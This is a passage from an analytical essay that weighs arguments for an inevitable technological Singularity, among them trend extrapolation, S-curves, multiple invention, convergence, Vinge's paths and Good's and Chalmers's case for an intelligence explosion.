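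"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" does not call its doomsday inevitable. It proposes that governments hold population steady by bringing the average family down to slightly more than two children, perhaps through taxes on larger families. Families did shrink to about that size, mostly without such measures. The paper also notes that the curve fails when extended backwards, since it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

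### Henry Adams and the square root

Half a century before, the American historian Henry Adams had calculated an even earlier date. His essay, dated 1 January 1909 and later printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, borrows the idea of a "phase" from chemistry, where water can be ice, liquid or steam. Adams divided the history of human thought into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025.

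*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams as a forerunner of the Singularitarians and notes that he first derived his acceleration from the doubling of coal output. His arithmetic fails because the result depends on the unit of time, which a law of history cannot do. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. The series also never reaches an end date. After the four-year phase come phases of about two, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and the length never falls below one year. Adams reached a final date only because he stopped calculating. He did present the exercise as an experiment, and left the real formula to physicists.

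### Is every exponential the start of an S-curve?

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who has spent decades fitting logistic curves to data, is the most persistent critic of Kurzweil's law. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that growth in nature and society is always logistic, and that people who see an exponential are looking at the early part of an S-curve.

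An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential in its early stages. When the S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by *p*/(1 − *p*). The gap is 11% at 10% of the ceiling and 15% at 13%, which Modis takes as the point where nobody could still confuse the two. By then the quantity can grow only about sevenfold before reaching its ceiling. Modis also looked for the point at which a growing quantity starts to have a serious effect on society, and found it between 7% and 13% of the ceiling for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. On this view, any trend that is already changing the world can grow at most fourteenfold, which is far too little for a Singularity.

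Kurzweil replies, according to Fisher and Severini, that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves take to level off. He can also point to his cascade, in which a new technology may start where an old one stops. Modis replies that cascades level off too, since several small S-curves can lie along one large S-curve. The discovery of the chemical elements followed this pattern, with four waves over three centuries.

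In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and concluded that use had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. By 2025, according to Fisher and Severini, the figure was about 92% and still rising. They add that Modis had presented the number as notional. He had also allowed for a new S-curve after about a decade of slow growth. That allowance makes his theory harder to refute but also weakens it, because if another S-curve can always follow, a plateau is no more final in his theory than in Kurzweil's.

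Modis's forecast for transistors has also failed. In 2012 he expected the number per processor to grow less than eightfold before growth stopped in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise. But growth was slower than before, with the number doubling about every 2.9 years rather than the two years Moore's law predicts.

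An S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate before growth starts to slow. Modis himself fitted an S-curve to two thousand years of population data and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He is surely right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever, but we can't infer from this whether computing will level off before or after machines surpass people.

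### Who chooses the milestones?

Technology as a whole has no measure like calculations per dollar, so Kurzweil uses milestones. A chart in his 2005 book plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with how long ago each happened on the horizontal axis and how long it took until the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which seems to show that history has been speeding up for billions of years.

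Many of the data came from Modis, who has described their flaws. He had fifteen timelines, but only twelve were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteen timelines contained 302 events in total, which he grouped into 28 clusters.

Even if every date were perfect, the chart could show acceleration simply because people remember more of the recent past. Suppose they remember one great event from roughly 100,000 years ago and others from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between these events are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Someone who compiled such a list in 1500 would get the same line, with the acceleration ending in 1500. Modis raised this possibility against his own work. He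 had been told that Facebook belonged on the list because it was "just as important as the Internet", and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that "singularity" refers to an event horizon and does not imply a point of infinity. This reply addresses the mathematics of infinity, but not the suspicion that the line comes from the way people remember history.

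Modis then used the milestones against Kurzweil. He assumed that all 28 are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a larger change. An exponential fits the resulting figures well, but so does the bell-shaped curve of the growth rate along an S-curve. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) places 1990 almost exactly halfway up the S-curve.

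The two fits look alike, but their forecasts are very different. The exponential predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then infinitely many by about the end of 2022. (The change per milestone grows exponentially, so the waits between milestones shrink by a constant factor, and change as a function of time follows a hyperbola.) The S-curve predicted one milestone in 2033 and the next in 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as the next milestone and dated it to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted.

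The 2025 paper starts again with the domestication of fire and uses 128 events in 14 clusters, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and Modis checked. It puts the peak of change at about the present and the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. The fit is close, but the result depends on Modis's judgement that AI is a single milestone equal to the internet. If historians later split the AI of the 2020s into three milestones, the intervals between milestones will shrink and the peak will move into the future.

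In a published discussion of Vinge's essay in 1998, the transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko also suggested that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the most exciting at the time. All earlier history, he thought, then looks like preparation for it. People first watched population, which seemed to be growing hyperbolically. When it slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed, they turned to space travel, then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko had once extrapolated his son's growth in the same way, working out with him how soon he would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

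Since then, computing has partly borne him out. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and enthusiasts began citing the number of processors, then the scores of AI models. Kurzweil would call this a cascade, but a fixed measure is needed to distinguish a cascade from a change of subject. Computing per dollar kept improving after clock speeds stalled, so on that measure the progress did continue. A list that moves from the first cells to the printing press to the internet fails the test because it has no fixed measure.

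### Sixty-two technologies, and the rising cost of ideas

If only computers improved exponentially, Kurzweil's law would describe only one industry. Béla Nagy and colleagues tested for this pattern more widely in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. They checked how well six proposed laws would have predicted later costs from various past dates, using only the data available by then.

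A generalised form of Moore's law, in which the cost of every technology falls exponentially at its own rate, forecast costs almost as well as any other model. This supports Kurzweil, since it shows that exponential improvement is common and can be forecast. But the rates differed widely, with computer hardware improving much faster than most chemicals, so the data do not show a single rate for technology as a whole. Forecasting errors also grew at an increasing rate as the forecasts extended further ahead. And the data cover only technologies for which someone had kept records, which probably leaves out many failures.

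The most accurate of the six was Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under this law, cost falls with experience, by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. If that percentage is 20% and total production doubles every five years, the cost falls by 20% every five years, as it would under an exponential law. Nagy and colleagues found that production tended to grow exponentially, which made the two laws hard to tell apart.

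The difference matters greatly to whether the singularity is inevitable. Under the exponential law, technology gets cheaper as time passes, whereas under Wright's law it gets cheaper as people make more of it, so progress would stop if production did. The study cannot show which law is right because it has few cases in which production stopped growing.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Chip density had kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. Across the American economy as a whole, research productivity had been halving about every 13 years.

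Fisher and Severini take this as evidence against people who expect accelerating progress, and it does count against Kurzweil's explanation. His model assumes that computing always adds knowledge in proportion to its amount, while Bloom's figures suggest that each further gain takes more research effort. The evidence doesn't contradict his chart, because chips kept improving at a steady rate, but they did so because companies and governments kept hiring more researchers. On these figures, the exponential would slow down if they stopped adding researchers. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop that broke in the 1960s, by turning money into researchers without waiting for the population to grow. The historical data don't show whether machines can do that, which is a question about self-improvement.

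### The forecasting record

Kurzweil has also published many predictions for specific years. He claimed 86% accuracy after judging 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009. Their verdicts divided about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought good for forecasts made ten years ahead. For 2019, 34 volunteers rated 105 predictions and found more than half false. The scores depend a lot on wording, since a device that exists but that hardly anyone uses may count as a hit or a miss.

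Some forecasts in the 2001 essay are easier to check. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012, at least in theoretical peak speed. He expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the leading consumer graphics card of that time, cost $1,599 and could do about 660 trillion very simple operations a second, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is about one-fiftieth of what he forecast, or a delay of about five years at the pace his formula assumes.

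Yet by 2025 AI could pass the popular version of the Turing test, which Kurzweil had predicted for 2029. Companies had made up for the slower hardware by spending far more than $1,000, on clusters of many thousands of chips, and by finding better methods. So a forecast can come true on time, or even early, although the trend it was based on has fallen short.

Recent figures are more striking than those in Kurzweil's charts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. The rate varies considerably from case to case. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later,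 a 750-fold drop that is much steeper than the estimated average. The estimate also covers only the price of abilities that machines already have, so it doesn't show how quickly they will gain new ones.

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been bolder than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

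Kurzweil predicted this kind of mistake in 2001, when he complained that even experts take an "intuitive linear view" and expect the coming years to bring as much change as the last few did. Todd's results are good evidence that he was right about how people forecast. They should also make everyone more willing to believe forecasts of rapid progress over the next few years, because people who extended the steep curves have been more accurate than those who expected the curves to flatten.

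Correct forecasts may be only weak evidence that the curves express a law, because a forecast supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories predicted something else. Below a tenth of its ceiling, an S-curve differs from an exponential by at most 11%. If an exponential law gives each year's forecast a 95% chance of success and an S-curve gives it 90%, ten successes in a row multiply the odds favouring the law over the S-curve by only about 1.7. The population curve of 1960 had matched the data for far longer than ten years.

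A law would also have to hold when circumstances change, which is why Karl Popper insisted on separating laws from trends. Kurzweil's best evidence on this point is that his chart of computing runs through two world wars and the Great Depression without a break. But governments did not try to stop computers from improving in those years, so the chart doesn't show whether the trend would survive such an attempt.

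## Do technologies converge, and does that settle where they lead?

Growth in computing power does not by itself explain why anyone must use computers to build a superhuman mind. Many writers fill this gap by appealing to convergence. The word can mean that fields merge, that separate inventors arrive at the same result, or that several routes lead to superhuman intelligence, so that blocking one would leave the rest open.

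### The merging of fields

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let people reprogram their own biology. Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would let them rebuild their bodies and send tiny robots into the brain to scan it from inside. The scans would help engineers build human-level AI, which is mainly what Kurzweil meant by robotics. He considered robotics the most powerful of the three because a greater intelligence could take over the other two.

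American officials were already promoting a similar idea. Mihail Roco, who led nanotechnology policy at the National Science Foundation, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist there, edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), the report of a government-sponsored workshop. They grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science under the label NBIC. They reasoned that living tissue and computer chips consist of the same building blocks at the scale of a billionth of a metre, so tools that work at that scale should serve every field.

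*Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) reprinted some of the workshop's forecasts. Direct links between brains and machines would transform factory work, "ensure military superiority" and make new sports and art forms possible. One contributor imagined a sixth sense for taking in a whole book at once. The forecasters also expected that "widespread consensus about ethical, legal, and moral issues will be built" along the way, which seems to treat people's approval as another product of the technology.

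Nordmann, a philosopher, was writing for 25 experts whom the European Commission had asked for a response. They agreed that the fields were converging and expected far-reaching results. Sensors and smart materials, for example, might form an infrastructure that people would notice less the better it worked. But the experts did not think that convergence by itself determined where the technologies would lead. In their view, technologies converge on a goal that somebody has chosen, so convergence always involves "an element of agenda-setting". Improving human performance was one possible agenda, and "battlefield domination" was another.

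The experts proposed that Europeans set up many programmes, rather than a single agenda, under the name "Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society". Each programme would address a particular problem, such as treating obesity or getting computers to process ordinary language. The experts preferred engineering *for* the mind and body, such as devices that help people monitor their own health, to engineering *of* the mind and body, such as implants that enhance healthy people. They also wanted social scientists to work alongside the engineers, and European research to be kept strictly separate from military ambitions.

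The experts were right that the merging of fields does not determine how the results are used, but setting an agenda gives less control than they hoped. One of their examples combines the molecules of a nerve cell with an artificial sensor to restore sight in certain kinds of blindness. A laboratory that succeeded would also have made a part for the intimate link between brain and computer that Vinge counted as a route to the Singularity, and someone with a different agenda could then use that part. Choosing goals affects what people build first and who pays for it, but may have much less effect on what becomes possible later.

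According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, from an EU-funded project on convergence, people came to regard the European experts' concept as the official European approach, and it inspired further research. But several Commission officials who shaped the debate had ideas largely unconnected to it. Researchers in another project, which ran from 2006 to 2009, were still asking when and why the fields had started to converge "and to what extent", according to CORDIS's *KNOWLEDGE NBIC*. *The debate about converging technologies* (Coenen, 2008) summarised a 266-page study for the German Parliament, much of it about the political initiatives that governments had launched under this name. In the United States, the National Science Foundation made convergence one of its ten "Big Ideas" in 2016. By then it defined convergence research as work that starts from a specific and compelling problem, which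 is close to what Nordmann's group had recommended.

Technological fields are merging, but this supports the inevitability claim less than Kurzweil suggests, because a project that depends on several fields can be delayed by any one of them. If a project needs results from four fields, and each independently has an 80% chance of delivering by a certain date, the chance that all four deliver is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Kurzweil's plan to scan brains with tiny robots and copy what they find is a project of this kind. AI reached its recent abilities without brain scans, because developers trained language models on text. Since then, computing has mostly contributed to biology rather than drawn on it, as when DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins.

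### Inventions with many inventors

The second argument for convergence is older. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) retells some of their cases in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

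Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention became inevitable once its preconditions were in place, but they did not think anyone could know it in advance. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton added another condition, writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Knowledge is hard to take back, but attention depends on what people want and fund, so even the strongest classic statement of the argument for inevitability leaves room for decisions.

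Kelly's best evidence comes from the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many people had made each discovery. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce. Kelly concludes that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes discoveries that nobody makes. If the average is one discoverer per available discovery, 37% have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Nobody can list the discoveries that were never made, so a list of multiple discoveries will always make invention look more certain than it was.

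In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy similarly complains that such lists prove that multiple discovery happens but do not measure how often. He therefore looked for surveys that start from a whole population of ideas. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom, another sociologist, asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result, and 63% said yes. But only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the typical project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. The two answers are compatible, because someone who completes 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

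Later studies give similar or lower rates. In a database of protein structures, where researchers deposit their results before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. At the US patent office, disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

These rates give a rough idea of how long the world would wait for another discoverer if the first gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the 10% rate may be more accurate for ideas that people can see are important, because they attract more researchers. The most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. He concludes that "the main trunk" of knowledge is robust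 and the branches and twigs are not.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, found much higher rates among major inventions. He researched about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them (55%), someone else had made a serious attempt or had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For 72 (38%), more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the patent scholar Lemley goes further, saying that teams working separately invent "almost all" significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support "almost all", unless many parallel efforts left no trace. Still, it fits Clancy's guess that important inventions have more backup inventors than ordinary ones.

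Scientists who cannot read one another's work also come to study different topics. During the First World War, citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study that compared paper titles and found that the two sides' topics grew less alike in each year of the war. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on problems like one that had stumped him for twenty years. If research could go in only one direction, decades of separation should have made much less difference.

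### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), generalises the idea that inventions eventually arrive. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If superhuman intelligence is possible, it is surely among those capabilities, so the conjecture would imply that someone will build it.

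The conjecture is more modest than it sounds. It gives no date, so a Singularity in ten thousand years would satisfy it as well as one in 2030. It concerns capabilities rather than particular machines; many kinds of aircraft, for example, can carry people across an ocean. It also applies only if development continues, so neither a nuclear war that ended research nor a government that halted all research everywhere would refute it.

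A permanent ban on superhuman AI alone would refute the conjecture, because other technologies would continue to develop while one important capability stayed out of reach. Bostrom acknowledged this possibility, along with the chance that some possible technologies are too difficult ever to develop. Anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that a selective ban must fail is therefore arguing in a circle. The conjecture may well be true, since it sets no deadline, but it needs evidence about how long people can keep a promise not to build something.

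### "The future of AI is already written"

The boldest recent version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, write that hard physical limits and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the water. Their argument has six steps:

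1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, so together they form a "tech tree" that people discover and do not design.
2. People invent things soon after they become possible, often in several places, and isolated societies arrive at the same basic technologies.
3. People can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
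4. AI that replaces workers completely will offer such advantages, because it will be far more competitive than AI that merely assists them.
5. Someone will therefore build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten its arrival or wait for others.
6. The benefits, which include longer lives and great wealth, will probably far exceed the costs, so people should hasten it.

For the second step, Barnett and colleagues cite the modern method of smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered on different continents in 1886, and the jet engine, which British and German engineers first ran within weeks of each other in 1937. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also compare Spain with the Aztec empire. After more than 10,000 years of separation,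 both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

The conclusion is about the automation of work, not the Singularity itself. But AI research is also work, so a fully automated economy would include machines that design better machines, which is where Good's intelligence explosion begins.

### Whether, when, in what order and in what form

A claim that an invention was inevitable can mean that someone would eventually build it, that it would appear at about a certain time, that it would come before or after other inventions, or that it would look roughly as it does. Multiple discovery supports some of these claims much better than others.

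A second inventor shows that a technology would have been built without the first, but only if whatever stopped the first would not have stopped the second too. If Bell had never filed his patent, Elisha Gray would have introduced the telephone. Similarly, a fever could have killed Wallace in Indonesia without affecting Darwin in Kent. But a law, a slump or a loss of interest can stop everyone at once. Knowing how to do something also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. Kelly describes how six wartime teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently found a formula for calculating when a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Four of the teams treated it as mere theory. Only two used it in experiments, and one of those went on to build the bomb.

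The wheel is an awkward example for Mechanize, whose founders list it among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Historians often attribute this to a lack of large animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Wheeled transport later spread to Mexico from Europe, so its presence there today doesn't show whether Mexicans would eventually have built carts on their own.

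Barnett and colleagues could respond that their third step does not apply to a cart without an ox, because it offers no overwhelming advantage. Drago calls this kind of argument unfalsifiable, since anything people fail to build can be judged afterwards as not decisive enough. He is right about judgements made afterwards, but people are predicting AI's advantage beforehand. If people saw that advantage clearly and still held back for a century, that would be strong evidence against Mechanize's argument.

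Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He argues that humanity has been getting better at acting on purpose, and that a civilisation that could do so reliably would be able to choose which technologies to develop. Past failures to control technology would then be a poor guide to the future. The essay does make this assumption, but Kulveit's objection does not show that coordination will improve in time.

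The evidence is better for Mechanize on *when* inventions appear. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Potter has since used the AI model Claude to estimate how early people could have made a wide range of inventions, and found that most came soon after they became possible. The Wright brothers, for instance, flew in 1903, and engines light and powerful enough for an aeroplane would have allowed a flight in the late 1880s at the earliest. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* also points out that an invention needs a market as well as being technically possible.

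GPT-4 is weaker evidence on timing than it seems. The two-year gap is short because laboratories with money to spend were already waiting for the computing power. Drago traces that readiness to choices that nobody had to make. Google published the research behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit with no prospect of a return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but Barnett and colleagues can hardly deny that choices affect timing, since they are asking engineers to join them and speed up the result.

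Drago also finds this recruiting suspicious, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution he considered certain. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person can consistently believe that something will happen anyway and want it sooner. But if one company can bring the date forward, others can push it back, and the time gained may be valuable. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism but points out that speeding up leaves society less time to adapt and prepare. He also notes that plenty of the world's water sits above the ocean in lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

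A tech tree only partly determines the order in which inventions arrive. Electric light has to come after electricity, but two inventions that both depend on electricity can arrive in either order. Ten inventions that share the same prerequisites and do not depend on one another can arrive in 3,628,800 orders. Drago's example is that people can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows. He wants developers to build defences before the dangers they protect against, a strategy known as differential technological development. The record of multiple discovery does not rule this out. Whether it works for AI depends on how much of the dangerous systems' own technology the defences need.

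Kelly believes that technology has a direction, but he also makes the best case against strong determinism about the form it takes. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs had different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly thinks that the electric bulb was inevitable but that no particular version of it was. Even the six versions of the nuclear formula differed in notation and assumptions. Such differences could decide whether people survive if the technology is a superhuman machine, though they might seem trivial in a light bulb.

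The same applies to how a technology arrives and who controls it. Both keller and senyakk grant Mechanize's claim about where technology leads, but think much is still left to decide. keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but points out that Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India did. senyakk, in *human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but holds that the distribution of its benefits is not, because it depends on who owns the machines.

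Barnett and colleagues begin by asking whether AI will take the form of assistants or of independent agents. The history of invention doesn't answer that question, and they rely instead on an argument about competition. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any people. This argument doesn't depend on whether people have invented the same thing more than once.

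Multiple discovery does support the claim that if one company gave up on superhuman AI, another would very probably carry on, and the delay might be short. People recognised the importance of superhuman AI long in advance, and many well-funded teams are pursuing it, so by Clancy's reasoning it belongs to the trunk and not the twigs. But the companies could still all stop for the same reason.

### Many roads to one end

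Vinge described four paths to superhuman intelligence: AI, networks, links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called their number "another reason for having confidence" that superhuman intelligence would arrive, but he gave no probabilities. If, for illustration, each path has a 30% chance of success and the four are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 76%, so the Singularity would be likely even though each path is unlikely to succeed.

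But Vinge himself says the first three depend on better computer hardware, so they could all fail together. The table keeps each path's overall chance of success at 30% and changes only how much of the risk of failure those three share. It assumes that they can't succeed without better hardware, that they are independent of one another once they have it, and that the biological path doesn't need it.

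| Chance that hardware improves enough | Chance of each hardware path if it does | At least one of the three succeeds | At least one of all four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 66% | 76% |
| 60% | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| 50% | 60% | 47% | 63% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 51% |

In the last row, hardware is the only obstacle, so the three paths succeed or fail together. Vinge then has two independent paths instead of four, and the total drops to 51%. If the biological path depended on the same hardware, the total would drop to 30%, the same as for a single path.

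Shared dependence can also strengthen Vinge's argument. If someone in 1993 gave hardware a 50% chance of improving enough, as in the third row, and later learned that it had, their estimate for each of the three hardware paths would rise from 30% to 60%. Their estimate of the chance that at least one of the four paths succeeds would rise from 63% to about 96%. Hardware has improved enormously since 1993, although nobody knows how much is enough for each path. And 96% is too high if the paths share anything else that could fail, such as investment, electricity, a supply of advanced chips or permission from governments.

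The merging of fields makes such shared causes more common. Biologists now rely on computing to read genomes and design molecules, so even Vinge's fourth path depends on the hardware that supports the other three. Roco and Bainbridge's convergence therefore weakens the argument from many paths, because merged fields are less able to serve as backups for one another. It may still make a Singularity more likely overall by improving every path's chances. If four paths each have an 80% chance and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 80%, compared with about 76% for four independent paths at 30% each.

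More paths make success more likely, but never certain. Vinge listed four, but if each path independently had a 30% chance of succeeding, it would take thirteen to reach a 99% chance that at least one would succeed.

The different paths to superhuman intelligence may not lead to the same place. People with improved brains and a machine that thinks for itself would both qualify, but few people who hope for one would be satisfied with the other. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, like Vinge, took the number of paths as grounds for confidence. He thought the paths would join up because people with enhanced minds would be better at science and so would build superintelligent machines sooner. This is plausible if those people still want to build the machines, but they would also be better than anyone today at working out whether they should, and at making an agreement not to.

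## Would self-improving machines set off a runaway?

The trends in computing and the record of parallel invention both concern machines that people improve. An intelligence explosion would begin when machines took over that work, so it could happen even if human researchers were finding progress harder every year. Self-improvement is therefore the most powerful premise in the case for a Singularity, but it has the least historical evidence to support it.

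### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better one, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He did not explain why the ability to design better machines would lead to an explosion. He also said that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out this condition, though an article in Gizmodo includes it. He expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess about today's AI. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

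*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, spells out the steps. Chalmers calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
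2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The economist Robin Hanson found this conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce such intelligence anyway. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between people and mice.

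Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may arise on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on one of them, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers accepted that the argument from evolution should play only a secondary role.

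The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the method to produce a genius. Copying a brain has the same limit, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so the extension premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

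The amplification premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers and can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. This chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports the thesis mainly with one comparison, suggesting that Alan Turing's design abilities were not so far above an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

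A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much depends on this thesis by imagining a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers. By Good's reasoning, a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow, but few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily train teachers who are 10% better, and pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. Machines that design machines may escape that limit, because they can redesign the "brain" as well as the lessons, but Good's argument doesn't show that they will.

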